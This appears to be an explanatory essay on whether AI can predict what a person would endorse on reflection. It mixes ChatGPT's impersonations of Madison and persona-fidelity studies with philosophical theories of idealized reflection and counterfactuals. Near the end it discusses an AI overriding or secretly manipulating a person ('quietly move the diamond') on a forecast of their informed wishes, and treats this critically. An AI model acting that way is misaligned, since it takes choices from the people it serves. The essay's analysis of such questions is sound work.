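# Predicting a thinker's considered views: whether an AI can tell what a person would endorse on reflection

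## The question and its terms

A person's considered view on a question is the view they would hold after thinking it through with the relevant facts and the best arguments. People often guess at one another's considered views, as historians do for the dead and relatives do for patients who can no longer speak. Since ChatGPT's release at the end of 2022, anybody can also ask an AI to guess the considered views of almost anyone who left enough writing behind. How accurate such guesses can be depends on exactly what is being guessed, which most people who make them never specify.

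The journalist A. J. Jacobs made one of the better-known attempts, in an essay for *Time* taken from his 2024 book *The Year of Living Constitutionally*. He was trying to live by the original meaning of the US Constitution and wanted to consult James Madison, its chief framer. He asked ChatGPT what Madison would say about how to fix America, adding "Please answer as James Madison", and got advice against tyranny and faction. When he asked for a message to Donald Trump, he got a stern one about the press, immigration and NATO. He then asked whether the Second Amendment protects AR-15 rifles and received seven paragraphs of pros and cons. When he demanded a yes or no, the answer was "No". Asked about the Christian baker who refused to make a wedding cake for a gay couple, the chatbot, answering as Madison, sided with the baker.

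Jacobs had reasons for doubt. The same software had recently told his son that Jacobs had a daughter named Tibby, when he has three sons and no daughters. A columnist at the gun-rights site Bearing Arms disputed the rifle answer in *Can AI Tell Us What James Madison Would Have Thought About Bans* (2024). But it is not obvious how either man could show the other to be wrong, because it is unclear what the chatbot's answers should be checked against.

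### Four things called a "view"

An answer key could use any of four views. Madison's stated view is what he said or wrote on the question, whatever his motive. His sincere belief is what he believed at a given time, whether or not he told anyone. His considered view is what he would have held after some specified process of reflection. The correct view is the right answer to the question, regardless of who holds it.

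For AR-15s, the first two answer keys are blank, because Madison died in 1836 and had no opinion about a twentieth-century rifle. The other two are his considered view, which nobody can look up, and the correct view, which people tend to substitute for it. Readers who think the Constitution protects the rifle will feel that the chatbot got Madison wrong, and those who think it doesn't will feel that it got him right, though neither judgment rests on evidence about Madison.

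An invented case shows how much the four can differ. Harriet Lisle writes about public health in a port town in 1830, and the question is how many days the harbour should hold a ship that arrives from a fever coast. In her column for a newspaper that shipowners pay for, she argues for ten. Privately she believes in forty, the traditional figure. If she had a free month to study the logs of every ship the port had held in twenty years, including the day each sailor fell ill, she would find no new case after the fourteenth day and settle on fifteen. The right number is five, because the fever always shows within five days. The later cases in the logs were a milder illness that no physician of 1830 could tell from it.

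So the answer is ten, forty, fifteen or five. An AI system that predicted "ten" would forecast Lisle's next column well but do badly at everything else. Reflection took her closer to the truth without getting her there, and with worse logs it could have led her further away. A considered view can therefore be wrong. Whether it is correct depends on what goes into the reflection, and theories of idealised reflection differ a good deal on what should.

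### What the question has to specify

The four senses need different inputs. A correct view depends only on the question. A sincere belief depends on the person, the question and the date. A stated view depends on those and on the audience too. A considered view needs a starting date and one thing more, the reflection procedure: what information and arguments the person meets, in what order, for how long. Written as a function, the target of prediction is

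considered view = C(person, question, starting date, reflection procedure).

"What would she think?" fills in the first slot and usually the second. The question has no answer until someone fills in the other two, just as "how far is it?" has no answer without a starting point. If the procedure is a month with the port's logs, Lisle reaches fifteen. If she also has a modern textbook that separates the two illnesses, she reaches five. If she spends the month with only the shipowners' arguments, perhaps she ends at twelve.

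Madison's career shows why the date matters. In 1791 he objected that Congress had no constitutional power to create a national bank, but in 1816, as president, he signed a bill creating one. He answered the charge of inconsistency in a letter of June 1831, *Mr. Madison to Mr. Ingersoll*. He had not changed his mind about what he called "the original question". But the first bank had run for twenty years with yearly recognition from Congress and the acquiescence of the nation, and he argued that such a course of precedents ought to overrule one man's "individual opinions" about what the text means. A chatbot asked whether Madison considered a national bank constitutional could therefore be right to answer either yes or no, depending on the year.

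The letter also complicates the rifle answer. If Madison thought long practice could settle a constitution's meaning, his verdict on the AR-15 may depend on whether he is first told about two centuries of statutes and rulings. ChatGPT answered "No" without specifying whether he had been told.

Even the question put to the thinker is easy to specify badly. In November 2010 the US Supreme Court heard argument in *Schwarzenegger v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, on a California law that restricted the sale of violent video games to minors. Justice Antonin Scalia pressed the state's lawyer on whether the First Amendment had ever made an exception for portrayals of violence. Justice Samuel Alito suggested that Scalia really wanted to know "what James Madison thought about video games". Scalia said no, he wanted to know what Madison thought about violence, and whether anybody believed, when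 the First Amendment was adopted, that it made an exception for speech about violence. The two questions differ in how they could be answered. Scalia's is about what people believed at a known date, so archival evidence might settle it. Answering Alito's requires a procedure, because somebody has to explain to Madison what a video game is, and the explanation could easily decide his answer.

Some builders of AI systems have encountered this problem and let users choose the procedure. *Mubeen AI* (2025) describes an Arabic language model that can play figures from the Islamic past in two modes. In the "authenticity" mode, the persona can draw only on the figure's own writings and reliable biographies from the period. If a user asks about artificial intelligence in this mode, the persona replies that it has no knowledge of such a thing and asks for a description so that it can see which principles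 of the law might apply. The other mode applies the figure's methods and outlook to present-day issues. Switching modes changes the answer the user gets from the same scholar, though neither answer is a mistake.

### Three steps, each of which can fail

Predicting a person's considered view from the record of their life involves three steps. The AI system has to infer the person's beliefs from their words, then infer their considered view from those beliefs, and its output must match that view.

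Madison's statements about a bill of rights show how inferring a person's beliefs from their words can go wrong. In October 1788 he told Thomas Jefferson that he had always favoured a bill of rights, but had never thought its omission "a material defect", and wanted it added only because others so anxiously desired it. By January 1789 he was running for Congress in a district where he was rumoured to oppose any amendment. In *James Madison to George Eve*, written to a man willing to contradict the rumour, he said it was his "sincere opinion" that the Constitution ought to be revised and that the first Congress should propose protections for conscience, the press and jury trial. He won, and pushed the amendments so hard that Noah Webster attacked him in a New York newspaper under the name "Pacificus". Two days later, in his letter to Richard Peters of 19 August 1789, Madison called the effort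 a "nauseous project of amendments".

In a reprint of Madison's letter to Jefferson, the editors point out that scholars disagree about whether he was pandering, that is, stating a view because his audience wanted it. Some think he was seeking a seat, and others think he was taking account of allies who wanted both the Constitution and a bill of rights. But the letters are less contradictory than they look. He admitted even to Eve that he had never seen the serious dangers that alarmed others. He gave Peters seven reasons, most of them about promises made in Virginia and ways to disarm the opposition, but the first was that declaring essential rights was "not improper in itself", and he said he had always thought so. How much he seems to care varies between the letters. A predictor who read only the letter to Eve would get the direction of Madison's belief right but its strength badly wrong,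 and strength greatly affects how a person responds to a counterargument.

Getting from a belief to a considered view is a different sort of problem because it involves a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. An example is "If Lisle had read the logs, she would have settled on fifteen." Being certain that she believes in forty isn't enough to establish this claim. We also need to know how figures affect her, whether she trusts them over tradition, and how she behaved the last time evidence went against her. Inferring a considered view from this kind of record is extrapolation. We can sometimes check the result for a living person by running the procedure and waiting, but we can't do this for Madison.

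Even if both of those steps go well, and a good biographer could say with confidence what the person would conclude, the AI system may still produce something else. The Forward reported in 2023 on an app whose simulated Henry Ford would not be honest about Ford's antisemitism. The app ran on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model with a mechanism that flagged controversial content, and its developer acknowledged this as a limitation. Ford's beliefs are well known, so the first step was not the problem. Other distortions come from the people operating the system. Brendan Gillis of the American Historical Association told the Boston public broadcaster GBH (2026) about a museum exhibit by the conservative media group PragerU in which an AI John Adams referred to the commentator Ben Shapiro. Gillis said an AI Jefferson is always going to have "a little bit of 2026 in there". Rabey (2026), in *Founding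 Fathers change their minds, lose their fingers in AI videos*, found that the opinions of the founders in political clips seem to match those of whoever made the clip.

If each of the three steps came out right four times in five, independently of the others, all three would be right about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51). Errors can also cancel, so a correct final answer is weak evidence that the reasoning behind it was sound. A test that compares an AI system's output with a thinker's published writings checks only stated views, so it does not test the first two steps.

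### What the machine does

ChatGPT is a language model with a chat interface. A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Engineers train the function on an enormous body of text, repeatedly adjusting its billions of internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. To write an answer, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers then train the model further so that its output reads like the replies of a helpful assistant. The Integrity Institute, in *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, infers from this mechanism that the output is statistics and not independent judgement. That may be too quick, since a very good predictor of Madison's next sentence would have to capture something of how he reasoned. But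 the mechanism undercuts Jacobs's remark that ChatGPT had "ingested everything Madison ever wrote", because even if it had, it was also trained on a great deal that other people wrote about Madison, including people who quoted him in arguments about guns.

Jacobs's request used persona prompting, which means instructing a language model to answer as a described person would. The instruction is text added to the start of the model's input, and it makes some continuations more likely than others without changing the model itself. Small differences in wording or in the model's training can alter the result. When the Freedom Forum tried the same approach in *An Interview With James Madison — via ChatGPT — About the First Amendment*, the output was a refusal to be the "real" Madison, with speculation about his views instead.

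Fine-tuning goes further by continuing to train an existing model on a chosen body of text, such as one author's works, which changes the model's internal numbers. *Beyond Profile* (2025) did this with the Chinese writer Lu Xun, and the resulting system beat the comparison systems on his style and on comprehension of his opinions. The paper does not examine whether the simulated beliefs stay consistent over the long term, which is a large gap for anyone who wants to extrapolate from them.

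How deep does the impersonation go? Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, built fifteen historical personas, Darwin and Aristotle among them, mainly on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. For the fine-tuned versions they used 300 questions and answers per persona, and another language model wrote the answers in character, so that their Darwin learned from a machine's idea of Darwin. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity and sorts true statements from false ones, and scaled it so that a typical falsehood scored 0 and a typical truth 1. Fine-tuning raised the score of falsehoods that the persona would have believed, such as that light travels through an aether, by only 0.05. The model played the part and went on representing the claims as false. (The probe may be tracking something other than belief,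 such as how coherent a sentence is, as the paper concedes.)

This need not matter for prediction, since an actor can portray Darwin accurately without believing in the aether. A different result is more worrying. When Sturgeon and colleagues attributed one of these period beliefs to the fine-tuned persona and objected that many experts disagreed, it stood by the belief 14.2% of the time. A more intensive method of training a character raised that to 62.3%. Reflection consists largely of meeting objections, so a simulated Darwin who gives up a belief at the first vague objection is a poor guide to how the real Darwin would have met a good one. A persona that holds firm more often may still not do so where Darwin would have.

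### Who needs the answer

Historians and teachers mostly want to know what a person sincerely believed at a given date, so a simulation that drifts into present-day views hinders them. Judges who read a constitution by its original meaning want something close to that, though critics suspect them of wanting more. After oral argument in the video-game case, the Constitutional Accountability Center, a progressive legal group, criticized Scalia for an originalism that tries to guess what Madison would have done with today's technology. Judging by the transcript, that criticism fits Alito's joke better than it fits Scalia's reply.

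Families of incapacitated patients need these predictions most urgently. When a doctor asks what the patient would have chosen, the family has to specify a person, a question, a date and a procedure for reflection, usually without realizing it. The person is the patient as they were before the illness, the question is whether to accept this particular treatment, and the date is the last time the patient could decide. The procedure is roughly to suppose that the patient had heard the prognosis the family has just heard. The family's only evidence may be a stated view, such as a remark the patient made to a particular audience at a funeral ten years ago.

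Designers of AI systems need to answer this question for all their users. *Claude's Constitution*, in which Anthropic sets out how its Claude models should behave, describes helpfulness as care for people's "deep interests and intentions" rather than "pleasing the user". A system built to that standard has to estimate from what its users type what they would want on reflection, and act on that estimate.

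## What makes a view considered

Philosophers were describing procedures of reflection long before anyone wanted a machine to simulate them. They mostly wanted to explain what justifies a moral principle or what makes something good for a person. Each description also specifies an imaginary version of the person, with certain knowledge and abilities, whom a predictor could simulate. These versions differ a good deal, so a predictor that predicts one version's views exactly may be badly wrong about another's.

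### Judgments in balance

John Rawls's procedure, from *A Theory of Justice* (1971), starts with what he called considered judgments, which are moral judgments that people make with confidence, in a calm moment, and with nothing to gain from the answer. Despite the similar name, they are only the starting material for a considered view. Harriet Lisle, the invented writer on quarantine, has many such judgments before she opens any logs.

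Next, she reflects by looking for general principles that would account for her judgments, finding where the two clash, and revising one or the other until they agree. Rawls called the end state reflective equilibrium. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, this process is the dominant method in moral and political philosophy.

Suppose Lisle judges that the harbour may hold a healthy sailor for weeks against his will, but that the town may not lock up a healthy weaver because there is fever in his street. She also accepts that people who pose the same risk deserve the same treatment. If the sailor and the weaver pose the same risk, she has to give up one of these three beliefs. The method doesn't determine which. The Encyclopedia.com article *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that she need not favour any type of belief over another, and has to go by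 what seems most likely to be true after thorough reflection. So even with a complete list of Lisle's beliefs, a predictor would need to know how strongly she holds each one to tell which she would give up.

How much work this takes depends on how much she considers. In narrow reflective equilibrium, she finds the principles that best organize the judgments she already has, which *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* compares to writing a grammar that describes how somebody speaks. A historian with Lisle's collected works could attempt that. In wide reflective equilibrium, she also weighs rival moral theories and the philosophical arguments for them. Rawls's own formulation includes all the relevant theories and arguments, which nobody could finish weighing, and he didn't assume that anybody would.

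Philosophers also disagree about whether the end state of reflection is a fact about a person's mind. *Rawls' Concept of Reflective Equilibrium and Its Original Function* contrasts Rawls's own account, which is partly psychological, with Norman Daniels's influential and deliberately non-psychological reading of it. An AI could try to predict Lisle's equilibrium if it is a state she would reach. But if equilibrium is a matter of which propositions fit together, finding it is closer to solving a logic problem, and her temperament doesn't matter.

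### Informed selves and their advice

Related accounts, which Connie Rosati (1995) calls "Ideal Advisor" accounts, hold that a person's good is whatever that person would want, or would want for themselves, with full information. Rosati counts Rawls, Richard Brandt and Peter Railton among their defenders. Loeb (1995) traces their appeal to the intuitions that nothing can be good for a person unless it connects somehow with what moves them, and that people's motives improve when they understand the facts.

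In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Brandt defines a rational desire as one that would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly confronts the relevant facts as vividly as possible. If Lisle clings to forty days because she saw a plague ship as a child, and the attachment weakens each time she pictures what is recorded in the logs, it fails Brandt's test. To apply the test, the predictor simulates Lisle herself as she would be after this process.

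Railton's account distinguishes the actual person from the same person fully informed. His example, in *Moral Realism* (1986), is a traveller named Lonnie who has an upset stomach and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids. The prediction should therefore be about what the informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink, not what he would drink himself, since he may not be thirsty.

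Michael Smith holds a similar view about reasons for action in *The Moral Problem* (1994). On his view, a person has reason to do what a fully rational version of them would want them to do, where a fully rational person has all the relevant true beliefs, no false ones, and desires that fit together. He later illustrated this with an example from the philosopher Gary Watson, in which a squash player has just suffered a humiliating defeat and wants to hit the winner in the face. A fully rational version of the player would walk over and shake hands. But the actual player is so angry that he would hit the winner if he got close enough to shake hands, so the fully rational version would want him to leave the court. An AI system that advised him to shake hands would be wrong, even if it had correctly simulated what the fully rational player would do.

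Smith also argues that all fully rational people would agree about what to do in given circumstances. If he is right, a predictor hardly needs to know whom the question is about, since Jefferson and Kant would give the same answer if they were fully rational. But people who ask a chatbot for Madison's opinion presumably want an answer that reflects Madison's own way of thinking.

In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), David Lewis argues that to value something is to want to want it. A smoker who craves cigarettes but wishes he didn't does not value smoking. Lewis holds that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it, which means picturing in detail what it would be like, not just knowing facts about it. On this account, a predictor should look for what a person would want to want after imagining it this fully.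 The smoker might come to value his health and still smoke, so anyone who tested a correct prediction of his values against his behaviour would wrongly count it as a failure.

### Extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, needed a procedure of this sort to say what a very powerful AI should do on humanity's behalf. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with a man named Fred and two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky calls the choice of A Fred's decision and the choice of B his "volition", meaning what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

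The diamond case is easy because learning where the diamond is would change Fred very little. A harder case is one where Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI and is asked what the code of a safe AI should look like. He would need years of education to answer, and different versions of him would probably write different programs. Today's Fred might not recognize any of those versions as himself.

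Yudkowsky offers three measures of how hard a case is. Distance is how difficult it would be to explain the extrapolated view to the present person. At short distance they would readily agree once it was explained, at medium distance they would need extended education and argument, and at long distance they would find the view incomprehensible. Spread is how unpredictable the result is. Muddle is self-contradiction, as in a man who would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. Yudkowsky admits that the measures are ad hoc, but a predictor could usefully include them with its answers. Lisle's move from forty days to fifteen is a short-distance case if seeing the logs would be enough to convince her. Madison's view of the AR-15 is probably at medium distance, because someone would first have to teach him two centuries of history.

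The extrapolation also includes people's wish to be better than they are. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. In fact, Fred hates Steve and made up that reason afterwards, though he also believes that hatred never justifies killing. If he felt less hatred, he would be horrified at his plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. The example assumes that the AI can read Fred's mind, whereas an AI with only his letters would have the reason he made up.

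Yudkowsky proposed that the AI extrapolate what humanity as a whole would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. It should act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. If those wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, it should call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

### Deliberated judgment

None of these accounts makes it easy to find out that a prediction was wrong. Cailloux and Meinard (2019) try to fix that with a definition in several steps in *A formal framework for deliberated judgment*. They come from decision analysis, which helps clients make decisions, and they wanted analysts to give recommendations that a client would really endorse.

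A topic, T, is a set of propositions that the person wants to make up their mind about. S* is the set of all arguments that bear on T. An analyst can read S* pragmatically, as the arguments available around the time of the decision, or idealistically, as every argument anyone could ever raise, including ones nobody has thought of yet. This choice determines much of the reflection procedure.

The next component is the person's stance towards the arguments. An argument *supports* a proposition if the person thinks they should accept the proposition provided the argument holds. One argument *trumps* another if the person thinks it makes the other ineffective. People waver about this, so Cailloux and Meinard introduce *perspectives*. A perspective is everything that shapes how the person would react to arguments at a given moment, including their mood and which other arguments they have in mind.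 An objection can trump an argument from one perspective but not from another.

An argument is *decisive* if no argument in S* trumps it from any perspective. A proposition is *justifiable* if at least one decisive argument supports it. It is *untenable* if, for each argument in its favour, there is a decisive argument that trumps it from every perspective. The person's deliberated judgment is the set of justifiable propositions:

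deliberated judgment = {t in T : some s in S* supports t, and no s′ in S* ever trumps s}.

A person's own standards determine their deliberated judgments, so someone who finds a terrible argument unanswerable will have a bad deliberated judgment. These judgments can also contradict each other. For example, a person with two equally credible weather forecasts, one of rain and one of sun, may end up accepting both.

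Unusually, the definition specifies no order for the arguments and counts only what holds up from every perspective the person could take. If an argument persuades Lisle when she hears it first but not when she hears it last, it isn't decisive. So when her answer depends on the order, the proposition may be neither justifiable nor untenable, and a predictor should report that.

#### How evidence could refute a claim about Lisle

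Suppose Lisle is alive and a biographer claims that her deliberated judgment favours fifteen days over forty. He builds a model of that judgment, in which the argument for fifteen is that the logs record no new case after the fourteenth day. He expects her to object that captains hide their sick, so he adds the reply that the harbour physician examined every sailor himself. He also needs to answer the case for forty, which is that forty days has kept the town safe for a century. His answer is that fifteen would have kept it just as safe if nobody falls ill after the fourteenth day.

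The analyst then asks Lisle whether she agrees that the logs argument supports fifteen. If she thinks lying captains would undermine it, he asks whether the physician's examination defeats that objection. He also asks whether she accepts his answer to the case for forty. If she accepts the model's answers here and to every other argument in S*, the model is what Cailloux and Meinard call operationally valid. The analyst can check this by asking questions, whereas nobody can put her into every possible perspective to observe her deliberated judgment directly.

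Now suppose she replies that the physician drinks with the captains and signs whatever they hand him. One such answer is enough to show that the original logs argument isn't decisive, because she has named a perspective, her present one, from which an objection trumps it. If the biographer has no other reply, his model is in trouble as well. (She might answer differently tomorrow, and the criterion allows for that, so he should ask more than once.)

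The biographer's conclusion could still be right, because there may be a better argument for fifteen, such as the records of a neighbouring port with a sober physician. Refuting the conclusion would require a rival model that supports forty but not fifteen and includes an answer Lisle accepts to every argument for fifteen. Under Cailloux and Meinard's conditions, two operationally valid models can't disagree, so the biographer would then have to give up his conclusion. In practice, the rival model's success would be provisional, because nobody can put every argument to Lisle.

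There are four conditions:

- *Answerability.* If she thinks from some perspectives that one argument trumps another, and from other perspectives that it doesn't, then there is a further argument that can trump the one she wavers about. This rules out changes of mind that come from mood alone.
- *Closure under reinstatement.* If an objection to an argument has a decisive reply, then there is an improved argument that does the same work, escapes the objection and attracts no new ones. "The logs show no late cases, and the physician checked every sailor" is meant to be an improvement of this kind.
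- *Bounded width.* No argument has infinitely many counter-arguments.
- *Bounded length.* There are no endless chains of arguments that trump one another, and no loops.

Cailloux and Meinard prove that when all four conditions hold, every proposition in the topic is either justifiable or untenable, at least one operationally valid model exists, and any such model gives exactly the person's deliberated judgment. But they call the conditions "quite heroic". Any slight rewording of an objection produces another one, and badly phrased arguments can lead people in circles.

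So they prove a second theorem with weaker conditions. It requires only a limited set of arguments that meets looser versions of the four conditions and covers the topic. A set covers the topic if every argument outside it either loses to one inside it or adds nothing to what the arguments inside already do. An analyst could treat the conditions as assumptions about how people reason, as hypotheses to test, or as rules the client agrees to follow, such as not changing her mind because of her mood. The paper reports no experiment, so it leaves open how many real people and topics would meet the conditions.

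### Could the informed self exist?

Cailloux and Meinard's account requires only a person who can answer questions, while full-information accounts require a fully informed version of that person. In the late 1980s and 1990s, several philosophers argued that no such fully informed person is possible. David Sobel made one of the main arguments in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), and Rosati made a related one.

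1. The informed self has to compare all the lives that the person could lead.
2. To compare them properly, the informed self has to know what each one is like from the inside.
3. Some lives are the way they are partly because the people living them don't know about the alternatives.
4. Nobody can know about the alternatives and also experience what it is like not to.
5. So no single mind can make the comparison.

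Sobel's example is an Amish life, led by someone who doesn't know what other lives are possible. A defender of full-information accounts can reply that the informed self lives the lives one at a time, forgets each before starting the next, and recovers all the memories at the end. But by then the informed self also remembers the other lives, so it can't recall the Amish life from the viewpoint of someone who knew nothing else. Rosati adds that the informed self must have a particular character in order to react to anything. A timid person and a bold one would react differently to the same memory of a storm at sea, and "full information" doesn't specify which of them to simulate.

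Another objection is that a fact's effect on people depends on what they have already learned and how the fact is presented. J. David Velleman argued in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988) that the same fact can move a person differently as a statistic, a picture or a story, and that there is no neutral format to prefer. Full information settles which facts a person has, but not their order or presentation. Fully informed versions of Lisle could therefore disagree, in which case "what Lisle would think with full information" may have no single answer.

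The remaining objection, which starts from the intuitions Loeb identified, is that the informed self may be too different from the actual person. The informed self's wishes are supposed to matter to Lisle because they are in some sense her own. But taking in all the information would change what she cares about, perhaps beyond recognition, so the better informed the imagined self is, the weaker the claim that its wishes are hers. Sobel added that the informed self might see an ordinary life as we would see life after severe brain damage, and conclude that the actual person would be better off dead.

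In *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith illustrates the worry by taking "full information" literally and imagining a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world is full of tiny mirrors with light bouncing among them in complicated patterns. Galaxy Joe can't explain its appeal, but he insists that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can see the value of the puppies, and doesn't know whether Galaxy Joe has discovered something precious or gone mad.

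#### Asking for less

Most of these problems are smaller if the reflection is more modest. Lisle doesn't need to know what it is like to be Amish to decide how long to hold a ship. A real person could spend a month with the logs, in an order that somebody could write down, and Lisle would still be recognizably herself afterwards. The objections were aimed at theories that define a person's good by what the ideal self would want. Predicting a considered view doesn't require defining a person's good, so the prediction can be based on any procedure that its users care about, as long as the procedure is stated.

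Somebody has to decide when the reflection should stop. Carlsmith asks why, if ten copies of a person could think for a thousand years, a hundred copies shouldn't think for a billion. Wherever the reflection stops, a little more thought might have exposed a mistake. One partial remedy is to proceed in small steps and have the person approve each before taking the next, but a long enough series of steps can still lead to views the original person would have rejected. Another is to simulate many versions of the person and let them vote, but they may disagree about which voting rule to use.

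Carlsmith suggests, in part, accepting that his ideal selves may disagree. Even if they disagree about a great deal, hardly any of them would want to spend their lives eating bricks, so doing that would be a mistake for him. Yudkowsky builds a similar asymmetry into his proposal. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our very distant future selves would attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. He says that may be a poor reason to make people eat cheesecake now, but it is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying it. This suggests that "she would come to regret this" can deserve some weight in a prediction even when the future self is so distant that "she would come to want that" deserves very little.

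### Whether a considered view has authority

Even if an AI correctly predicts what a person would think on reflection, we need a reason to care about that view. For some questions, the reason is that reflection helps the person get the facts right. Lisle should prefer her view after reading the logs because they record when sailors fell ill, which doesn't depend on what she thinks. Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, calls this the natural answer and argues that many of the philosophers who most need it can't use it.

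He uses a watch as a comparison. We keep the battery charged because the watch can show the wrong time, and a charged battery helps keep it accurate. If the reading determined the time, a dying battery would do no harm, since any reading would be correct. Some philosophers think that our attitudes make things valuable, so on their view there is no independent value for our attitudes to get right or wrong. He asks why they then count only the attitudes we would have with full information, rather than the ones we actually have.

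Sobel replied that information makes sure a desire is about the real thing. Someone who reaches for a glass of petrol, believing it is gin, doesn't want petrol in any sense that should count. Enoch was not persuaded, and answered with *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. The petrol case seems to support Sobel, but it only involves a factual mistake. It doesn't explain why a wish should count for more because someone formed it calmly, or after reading more philosophy. Dale Dorsey argued in the abstract for a talk that critics and defenders of idealization have both overlooked how different its roles can be. That seems right, and correcting factual mistakes is the least controversial of those roles.

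Carlsmith had been inclined to think that his idealized attitudes determine what is valuable for him, and he looked for an idealization procedure whose results would deserve that status. He found problems with all three ways he considered of choosing one. If the choice depends only on the facts, full information is the best candidate, but a fully informed person may still not know how to settle conflicts among the things they care about. If it depends on the person's present attitudes, those attitudes become infallible, and the person may also be torn between procedures. If it depends on the person's *idealized* attitudes, the reasoning is circular and far too many procedures pass. Even brainwashing would pass, because someone brainwashed into loving paperclips will endorse it for teaching them what matters.

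Carlsmith concluded that idealized selves are advisers, and that we have to choose which of them to trust and how far. "Your counterfactual self does not bind you", he writes. A friend of his was distressed that his own ideal self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answered that the friend could decline to follow him. The friend would then be using his present, unreflective judgment to overrule his reflective one, which makes the answer less reassuring. But without an independent standard, it is hard to see why he would be wrong to do so.

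### Predicting a view and deferring to it

A person can accurately predict what they would come to think without knowing whether to treat that view as authoritative. Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would convert him too. He can now predict very well what he would think after reading it, but he still has to decide whether the book enlightens people or brainwashes them. Knowing that he would afterwards say it had enlightened him doesn't help, because he would say so either way.

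A perfectly predicted view can also simply be wrong, as Lisle's fifteen days is.

Deferring also involves choosing how to act on a prediction. In Yudkowsky's example, a helper who knows that Fred's diamond is in box B could advise Fred to ask for that box, open both boxes and let him look, hand him box B, destroy box A with a flamethrower, quietly move the diamond into box A, or let him choose wrongly so that he learns to be more careful. All of these are compatible with the same prediction of what Fred would want if he knew where the diamond was, but they differ in how much say he has.

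Yudkowsky says a human friend should not extrapolate Fred's wishes past the point where Fred would readily agree, because people are bad at extrapolation and too keen to interfere in others' lives for those others' own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend should defer to him, though Yudkowsky allows exceptions, such as parents and children. He thinks AI systems call for different precautions. But a system that overrides Fred today because it forecasts that a better-educated Fred would thank it relies on the same kind of claim that Yudkowsky tells people not to believe from politicians.

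The rule relies on Fred being there to object. Madison can't object to what a chatbot says about his view of rifles, and an unconscious patient can't object to what the family tells the doctor. The family still has to act on some prediction. They have good reason to keep it close to the views the patient actually held, since the patient can't correct them if they go further and get it wrong.

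## Whether there is a fact about what a person would conclude

A prediction of someone's considered view, whether it comes from a patient's family or a chatbot playing Madison, can be correct only if there is a fact about what that person would conclude. Suppose Harriet Lisle dies before she gets her month with the port's logs. There may be no fact about whether she would have accepted a fifteen-day limit. Philosophers have argued about facts of this kind since the sixteenth century, when theologians disagreed about what God could know.

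### Either she would have or she wouldn't have

Most people assume that either Lisle would have accepted the limit or she would have rejected it. Logicians call this assumption conditional excluded middle. If "A > C" means "if A were the case, C would be the case", the principle is

(A > C) or (A > not-C).

This claims more than it seems to. Nobody disputes that either Lisle would have accepted the limit or it is not true that she would have. Conditional excluded middle adds that if it is not true that she would have accepted it, then she would have rejected it. (Rejecting it here includes making no decision.)

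Robert Stalnaker defended the principle and David Lewis denied it, although they agreed on most of what a counterfactual means. Both relied on possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have gone. On their account, "If Lisle had read the logs, she would have settled on fifteen" is true if she settles on fifteen in the worlds most like ours where she reads them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles* explains that they disagreed about whether two worlds can be equally like ours. Stalnaker held that they can't, so there is a single most similar world in which Lisle reads the logs, and in that world she either settles on fifteen or doesn't. Lewis allowed ties. If she settles on fifteen in one of the tied worlds but not in another, then on his view it is false that she would have settled on fifteen and also false that she would not have.

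Lewis borrowed an example from W. V. Quine about the composers Georges Bizet, who was French, and Giuseppe Verdi, who was Italian. If they had been compatriots, would Bizet have been Italian, or would Verdi have been French? We have no good reason to think that a world where both are Italian is closer to ours than a world where both are French, so neither answer seems true. Lewis must then say that it is not the case that Bizet would have been Italian, and also not the case that he would not have been. *Talking about worlds* notes that even Lewis conceded this sounds like a contradiction.

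The way people talk favours Stalnaker. If someone tells you that it's not the case that you would live if you ate a certain mushroom, you conclude that you would die. Another argument uses probability. Imagine a fair coin that nobody ever flips. Most people say there is a 50% chance that it would have landed heads if somebody had flipped it, and a 50% chance that it would have landed tails. Those two claims can't both be true, so the chance that one of them is true is 50% + 50% = 100%, which is hard to explain if conditional excluded middle is false. In *Illusions of Commutativity*, Todd, Rabern and Schwarz argue that evidence like the mushroom example comes from how people use and interpret such sentences, and that we can explain it without conditional excluded middle.

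Stalnaker responds to the Bizet example by arguing that "similar" is vague. We can make it precise by counting a world where both composers are Italian as more similar to ours, or one where both are French. Either way, one of the two claims is true. So it is true that Bizet would have been Italian or Verdi would have been French, but there is no fact about which.

Even if Stalnaker is right that Lisle either would or wouldn't have accepted the limit, it may be indeterminate which. In that case, an AI system that answers "she would have accepted it" is no more correct than one that answers "she wouldn't have".

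### Whether "would" is ever true

In the Bizet example, the two outcomes are equally good candidates. The philosopher Alan Hájek, in *Most Counterfactuals are False*, argues that we are in trouble even when one outcome is overwhelmingly likely. Applied to Lisle, his argument runs:

1. If she had read the logs, there would have been some chance of her not settling on fifteen. (She might have mislaid a volume, or quarrelled with the physician.)
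2. So if she had read them, she might not have settled on fifteen.
3. If she might not have, then it is false that she would have.
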